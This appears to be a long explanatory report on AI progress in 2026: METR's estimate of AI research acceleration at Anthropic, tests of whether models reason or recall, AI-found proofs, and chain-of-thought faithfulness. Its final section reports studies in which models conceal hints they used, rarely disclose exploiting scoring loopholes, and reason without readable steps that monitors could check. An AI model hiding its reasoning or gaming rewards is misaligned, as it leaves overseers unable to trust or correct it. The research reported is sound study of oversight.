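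METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The overall judgment of "about 2" also draws on evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The team was not unanimous, and it said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR had much better information than any outsider,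 but readers have to trust its interpretation.

The figure matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if the doubling is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

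### A jump or a steeper line

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises 12 points a year and a new kind of model adds 6 points once. The index gains 18 points that year and 12 the next, but someone who fitted a trend break to the first year would forecast 18 for the second year too.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested Mythos might belong to a new tier of larger models. If the gain came from the extra size, progress could slow again once Anthropic's use of computing power returned to its trend.

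In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the results from public models alone could fit a jump with no change in the underlying pace, but argues that the results from unreleased models rule this out. Their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A mixture of a jump and a faster trend is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the points fitted quite well if the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave 1.69. These fits use few models with wide error bars, and dprkay chose which models to include after seeing the results. dprkay still thinks METR is probably right about a current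 pace of around 2x, with something closer to 1.5x for much of 2026.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which seems to be evidence against the jump. But dprkay points out that METR's statement may apply only to the change in slope. Under both readings, Anthropic has sped up, but the readings differ on how much of the past year's gain will be repeated.

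The break may have another explanation. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 with the first reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This could help explain METR's lower figure for all developers, since the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster progress.

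New data from OpenAI make it less likely that late adoption fully explains the speed-up. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models comes later in training, so it can't directly explain the change. But the recent trend covers less than a year, and ability does not necessarily grow in proportion to the fall in error.

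### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. The guess is subjective, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question and that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

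To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Cotra's argument starts from the fact that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

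algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making algorithmic progress *r* times as fast takes *r*² times as much labor, so progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on METR's estimates being right, so the agreement does little to confirm those estimates.

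Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that experiment compute continued its earlier trend. A company whose researchers can test ideas faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for tests, and when Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. METR's confidence about training compute does not answer the objection, because experiments are a separate use of computing power. The two figures may differ partly because of how credit is assigned, since AI would still be an indirect cause if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster.

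### The forecast METR's estimate surpassed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its fast-moving scenario AI 2027, had published forecasts less than three months before METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the group calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Adding 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same result, 1.72. Under the group's most aggressive model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. That speed-up was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

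Kokotajlo previously gave a 50 percent chance that, before 2029, AI would be good enough at research for a company to prefer it to the best human team. All the group's forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

A 1.7-fold acceleration is an estimate and can't be observed directly, as an Olympiad medal can. Whether it beat the forecast depends on both the total acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

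| Total acceleration | AI's share | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 |

Only the top row reaches 1.7. If AI's share were half, the total would have to be 2.4 to reach that figure. The bottom row would hardly be a surprise, since Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

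A forecast of 4 percent is also a reason to question METR's measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that METR was five times as likely to report its result if AI really had sped up progress at least 1.7-fold as if it had not. Someone who had fully believed the forecast would then raise their probability of such a speedup from 4 percent to 0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96), or about 17 percent. To accept METR's estimate outright, they would need stronger evidence or less confidence in the original model. Lifland and colleagues began looking for faults in their model, but they also said their conclusion depended on METR being right.

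## Testing for recall with new and altered problems

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both rise when models pass more tests, whether the models have learned to reason better or have seen more of the answers. Critics who favor the second explanation often say that language models only match patterns. Pattern-matching here means answering a problem based on its resemblance to training examples, without a procedure that would still work if the problem changed. Researchers can test for this by changing the names, numbers or rules of a familiar problem, or by adding an irrelevant detail. A model that relies on recall should then fail, while one with a general procedure should do about as well as before.

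### One school problem, changed four ways

Nadia has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8 pencils. How many does she have left? The answer is 3 × 12 − 8, or 28.

| What changes | New version | Right answer | Revealing mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Tomas has 3 crates of 12 lemons and gives away 8 lemons | 28 | Anything else |
| Numbers | Nadia has 4 boxes of 17 pencils and gives away 9 | 59 | 28 |
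| Irrelevant detail | Five of the pencils are shorter than the rest | 28 | 23 |
| Rule | All the numbers are in base 9 | 27 | 28 |

Changing the names in a problem doesn't change the calculation, so a model that fails the renamed version was relying on the wording. If the numbers change and the model still answers 28, it has recalled the old answer. Another wrong answer, such as 61, is harder to interpret because it could be an ordinary arithmetic error.

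A model that answers 23 has subtracted the five short pencils. It may have learned from thousands of similar problems that every number in a school problem is meant to be used, even though it has not memorized this one.

In base 9, "12" means one nine and two ones, or eleven. Three boxes of "12" pencils hold thirty-three, and giving away eight leaves twenty-five, which is two nines and seven ones, written "27". A model that answers "28" has used base-10 arithmetic despite the instruction. But people also make more mistakes in base 9, because they never practice it, so a moderate drop in accuracy does not show that a model lacks a general procedure.

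Passing is not conclusive either, because a model could have stored the template "boxes times contents minus gifts" and filled in the new numbers. But as a stored method works on more altered versions of a problem, having it becomes harder to distinguish from knowing how to solve the problem.

### How answers get into training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen unintentionally. Developers collect text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, quote them in papers, discuss them in forums and copy them into software repositories. Much of the research on contamination uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

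Developers usually try to remove contamination by deleting training documents that share a long run of words with a test question. This misses paraphrases and translations. Some developers also compare embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. This can catch a paraphrase but may also flag harmless problems that only resemble a test question.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can sometimes see what probability the model assigns to each token of a test question. Suppose its average prediction error is 1 bit per token on the published wording and 2 bits on an equally natural paraphrase. The published wording is then suspiciously predictable, and the model was probably trained on it. The most direct check is to write a new test by the same method and see whether scores fall.

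Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. The results are out of date, since the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the design is still good. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers disagreed. After further checks and a step to match the size of the answers to GSM8K's, 1,205 problems remained. The researchers called this set GSM1k and kept it private.

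A new version of a test is useful for detecting recall only if it is no harder than the original. When people were shown one problem from the new set, GSM1k, among four from the original, GSM8K, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.

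The models with the largest drops scored 8 percent lower on the new problems. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and most models from the French company Mistral showed some drop, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed almost none. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorization therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

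Phi-2's score dropped 6 percent on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, and it could not have seen any of them before. Recall had therefore inflated its original score but did not account for most of it. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean toward thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

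### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) generated new problems automatically by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filling in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a version called GSM-NoOp with a clause that looks relevant but isn't.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
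|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference to scores, changing the numbers made more, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered them by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

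Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models of the time were probably not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. Their best evidence came from a follow-up in which they showed some models eight solved versions of the same question before asking the version with the irrelevant clause. Scores hardly improved, although a few weaker models gained a lot.

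The evidence from changed numbers is weaker. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 95.0 to 91.7 percent, but a score of 95 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the drop is only 1.5 standard errors. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty and found a statistically significant drop for only 8. The new problems also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases. Only two models appeared to rely purely on patterns from training.

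That criticism does not apply to the results with irrelevant clauses, since sampling error cannot account for GPT-4o's loss of 32 points. However, writers of school problems rarely include a number for no reason, so a model that subtracts the small kiwis may be guessing wrongly at what the writer intended. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with a schoolchild who understands mathematics, but they offer no scores from actual schoolchildren. Better models in the table lost fewer points. The early reasoning model o1-preview lost about 15 points to the irrelevant clause, about half as many as GPT-4o.

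Newer models have mostly continued this trend. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when given irrelevant context. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) still produced the failure in Llama 3.3, an older open model, and traced it to one stage of the model's internal processing.

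*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested harder mathematics by altering problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent, while the scores of open-weight models fell much more. The open-weight models coped fairly well with changed vocabulary but did badly when the benchmark scrambled the text or turned it into a visual layout.

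However, these alterations do not change the answers, and the examinations are public, so a strong model could recognize an altered problem and recall its answer. GPT-5.4's result therefore shows that it can read an awkwardly presented problem, but it is weaker evidence against recall than a correct answer to a problem with new numbers would be.

Skilled adversaries can still find weaknesses in models. For the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts rewrote an olympiad-style problem without changing its answer, targeting its conventions and unstated assumptions. The success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 70 to 20 percent. The organizers chose this single problem as an example of a drop, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

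Reasoning models do better than conventional models on altered problems but can still be inconsistent. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested reasoning models on simple puzzles about Alice's family and friends, in which the details vary but the logic stays the same. They clearly beat conventional models, including much larger ones. But models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning still did well on some versions of a puzzle and badly on others, as expected if they rely partly on pattern-matching. Performance varied just as much in models that were also trained with reinforcement learning.

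### Changed rules

Changing a rule makes a test harder, because the model has to depart from a method that is almost always right. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0 and judging chess openings after the knights and bishops have swapped places. The models they tested are now very old, but the experiment also checked whether a model might have failed because it misunderstood the new rule. It did this with an easier task that required only understanding the rule. For arithmetic in a new base, that task was to give the next whole number.

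GPT-4's results on two-digit addition, when it wrote out its steps, were:

| Base | Understood the rule | Correct sums, no examples | Correct sums after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most base-9 addition problems wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in training data because programmers use them. Its skill at addition depended on its training with particular bases.

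Even so, 38.6 percent is far above what guessing could achieve, and 16 worked examples raised it to 88.4 percent. A model limited to recalling familiar sums could not have improved that much, because the examples did not contain the answers to the new sums. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some abstract skill but often relied on narrower procedures. GPT-4's accuracy also fell in programming, where it correctly worked out the output of 73.5 percent of programs under Python's normal rule and 24.8 percent under the altered one.

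In logic, the equivalent change is to replace true premises with false ones. For example, "all pigs can fly" and "Max is a pig" together imply that Max can fly, even though real pigs can't. GPT-4's score fell from 98.8 to 82.7 percent when premises contradicted common sense. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) found that prior knowledge also interfered with the logic of four large open models on one set of problems. They scored 86 to 93 percent when the premises agreed with common knowledge and 64 to 84 percent when they conflicted with it. On another set, conflict made little difference, and two of the four models did slightly better when the premises conflicted.

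### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its replies

In June 2025, an Apple team that included several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They made puzzles gradually longer while keeping the rules the same, rather than changing a problem's wording. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks, so a model that has the procedure should still be able to solve the puzzle as disks are added.

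The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than ordinary models on the easiest puzzles but did clearly better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the experiment had mistaken a limit on how much the models could write for a failure to reason. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move within a limit of about 64,000 tokens. The table assumes 10 tokens a move. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect solution for an imaginary solver that has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each move right.

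| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10 million | effectively 0 |

The limit makes success impossible from about 13 disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at around 8 to 10, where the list of moves fits easily within it. Small errors explain more of that failure than the limit does. A solver that understood the puzzle perfectly but made one mistake per thousand moves would still fail most of the time at 10 disks, because a single wrong move spoils the solution.

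Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that prints the moves, and they did well at puzzle sizes where they could not list the moves directly. This shows that they could state the procedure, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online.

His other objection invalidated part of the experiment. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the Apple team had counted the models' failures on those versions as errors. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, though it could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31. The Apple team suggested that the model's training data included few river-crossing puzzles of that size. This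 contrast is still the experiment's best evidence that the models depend on familiar examples.

Later reruns supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable river-crossing problems, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

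*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published by Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025, describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The researchers gave the strategy to many copies of a small language model, had each call produce a single move, and accepted a move only when it led by enough votes. Although the system did not discover the procedure, it showed that language models can carry one out at a length where the Apple team had found complete failure. That failure was largely a problem of reliability over long sequences, which better organization could fix.

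### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series so that memory of earlier problems would help as little as possible. He introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that skill at a familiar task may only reflect practice. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed space with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organizers keep some puzzles private.

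| Version | What it changed | Human baseline | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Colored grids with a new rule in each puzzle | About 64% on average on the public evaluation set | GPT-4o, about 5% (2024); o3 preview, 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several interacting rules, and rules that depend on context | About 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | Single digits at launch; GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% (December 2025); Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (February 2026) |
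| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal | People can solve every game | Below 1% at launch |

Language models scored poorly on the first version of ARC for five years. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and four years of larger models raised the score only to about 5 percent. Then o3, a reasoning model, passed the human average. If recall had been enough, the larger models should have improved sooner, because they were trained on much more text. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training, so the format was familiar, but the rules of the private puzzles were still new.

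AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to above the human average in less than a year. That average understates what people can do, because it includes test-takers who gave up or made careless mistakes. A group of people together solves nearly every problem.

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration as well as inference. A player sees a small game world and has to try actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so a model that wins by trying everything gets little credit. The launch scores came from models of early 2026, which predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those models did badly on the new format soon after the leading model had scored 84.6 percent on the older grid puzzles. This contrast is some evidence that part of the gain on grid puzzles was specific to that format.

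### Questions whose answers did not exist

The surest way to rule out a memorized answer is to ask a question that nobody had answered when the developers trained the model. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every July, all requiring written proofs. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

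The project MathArena gave the same problems to publicly available models as soon as the contest ended. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the 19 needed for bronze. The problems were equally new to all the models, so leaked answers can't explain the difference between 13 points and 35. But knowing standard techniques helps models solve olympiad problems, as it helps students. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra couldn't have memorized the answers to the 50 unpublished physics calculations, of which it got 49 right, but it could have used methods it had memorized.

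Forecasting contests guard against recall more strongly, because the answers do not exist when the contest starts. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that their lead was 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie.

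Metaculus calculates these points by dividing one side's probability for the actual outcome by the other's, taking the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100. A lead of 20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots, for example 61 percent against 50. A lead of 0.26 means about a quarter of 1 percent more.

Bots also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). During the contest, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning. The best bot had come third in the previous Cup.

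A forecaster can do well without much reasoning by copying other forecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, makes this objection to another comparison, ForecastBench. GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. The human scores came from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted interest-rate decisions as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices.

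Copying cannot explain every success. Astral Codex Ten describes a system that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Someone who only repeats market prices has no reason to expect a profit, which requires finding prices that are wrong. Much of the system's profit may come from speed, since it could search hundreds of markets every week for mistakes that would take a person hours to find.

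Good forecasts must depend on more than stored facts. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. A tie between bots and professionals is consistent with that prediction and does not show that bots will become better than professionals.

### The new proofs of 2026

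A model can't recall a proof of an open mathematical problem, because nobody has written one. The most famous case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution in 88 hours. They proved that a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

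The dispute over credit raises a question much like contamination, because someone who knows a promising approach could give a model a hint even if the published proof is kept out of its training data. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method, which may have been the hardest part, and the agents' achievement was carrying it out.

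Buckmaster and Alpöge later produced a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The problem is harder without that force, because no one can design it to push the fluid toward a blowup. But people and AI worked on the proof together, so it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

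The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2009. It concerns low-degree polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. An input's influence is roughly how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that input is flipped. According to the conjecture, if the polynomial's value varies appreciably, at least one input must have a substantial influence.

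This matters for quantum computing because a quantum computer that reads its data only a few times produces a function of this kind. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential input, then the most influential remaining one, until little uncertainty is left. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

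A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof checker Lean has certified the proof. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

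The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *「超知能」近づく？*, a September 2026 essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that experts who examined that summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they appeared. They see the language of "superintelligence" as marketing. Lean cannot settle whether the results are novel, because it accepts any valid proof, routine or original.

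Their argument is strongest against claims that a model had a wholly new idea. Most proofs combine known techniques, and a model that has read much of the mathematical literature may know a relevant technique that specialists in another field have missed. Finding that connection is valuable, but it is not inventing a technique. The Navier–Stokes dispute, in which a mathematician says the method was his, fits their argument particularly well.

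This does not show that the models were only recalling. To settle an open question, a model has to combine known steps in an order found in no training text, and one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. A system that copied the nearest stored example would prove something else. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which came after Gebru and Bender wrote, combined its steps in a new way, even if every step turns out to be old. Specialists with the same literature had been trying to find a proof for 17 years.

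Famous problems are a biased sample because companies announce their successes. Epoch AI looked more broadly and found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April. In 6 percent, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Those contributions were not necessarily complete proofs, but they suggest that AI is useful on new mathematics well beyond a few famous problems.

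The proofs give much less information about how reliably the models reason. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Ten thousand attempts would then produce at least one correct proof about 63 percent of the time, and Lean would separate it from the failures. This is not a model of what OpenAI did, because real agents build on each other's work, but it shows how a system that rarely succeeds on any one attempt can still produce a dependable result when a checker tests every attempt.

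Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, raised this problem in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), when OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results on October 6. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, its failure rate, or how it trained the model. The system could be a step toward general intelligence, he wrote, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a computer can check the answer. A published failure rate would help to distinguish between these possibilities, as would testing the system on problems that Lean cannot check.

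## Examining how models reach their answers

Even if OpenAI published its failure rate, the rate would not show how its system finds proofs. A bad method can produce a right answer. A student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 correctly gets 1/4, but canceling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. Researchers can expose a bad method by altering problems and checking the model's answers. To examine the method itself, they read the steps a model writes, trace the activity inside it, or compare it with an earlier version to see what training changed.

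### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, by adding hints, some of them wrong, to exam questions. If a model answers C without a hint and A when a hint points to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average and R1 in 39 percent, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

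These rates depend on estimating how often a model used the hint, since models sometimes change their answers by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 questions and would have made 5 of those switches without the hint. If its chain of thought mentions the hint on 5 of the 20 questions, the rate is 33 percent (5 of 15) rather than 25 percent (5 of 20).

The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that more reinforcement learning raised the disclosure rate only a little, and that the rate leveled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA. When models learned to exploit a loophole in the scoring, they disclosed it less than 2 percent of the time.

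However, the models did not need to write anything down to use these hints. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. A person needs a scratchpad to multiply six-digit numbers but not to add two small ones. On this view, Anthropic's result is a poor guide to harder problems, which models have to work through in writing.

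It is unclear how well the test works on newer models. Anthropic has reported in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, that these models no longer use the hints, which would leave them nothing to disclose. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this, though its author calls the project only modestly rigorous, and an AI system ran the experiments.

Researchers can also edit the written steps and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, or replaced it with a row of dots. If a model gives the same answer after a step is corrupted, that step probably did not matter. The effect varied greatly between tasks, so the answers depended on the written reasoning in some cases and were largely independent of it in others.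 The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggested that the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra computation that longer text allows.

### Answers without written steps

Newer models do answer some questions more accurately when meaningless text is added to the prompt. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that combine several facts and had them answer immediately, without a chain of thought. An example is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall the age and then use it to identify the element. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-fact questions from 46 to 60 percent. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but they give the model more computation before it answers.

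| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. None of the models did much better than chance on questions that combine four facts.

These results contradicted a January 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Leo Gao, who predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts in this way by 2026. His easier test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right all 128 times. Gemini also got his harder question right 80 percent of the time, with the help of the added numbers.

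The transformer architecture, which nearly all language models use, should limit this kind of hidden reasoning. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, each passing its results up to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that results from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring the limit as the longest chain of computation a model can complete without passing through something people can read.

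In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could do much more reasoning without written steps than earlier models could. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote new questions and compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To answer one group of questions, a model must start from a capital city, recall the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each row of the table identifies the same city less directly than the one before, which adds another fact to the chain.

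| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
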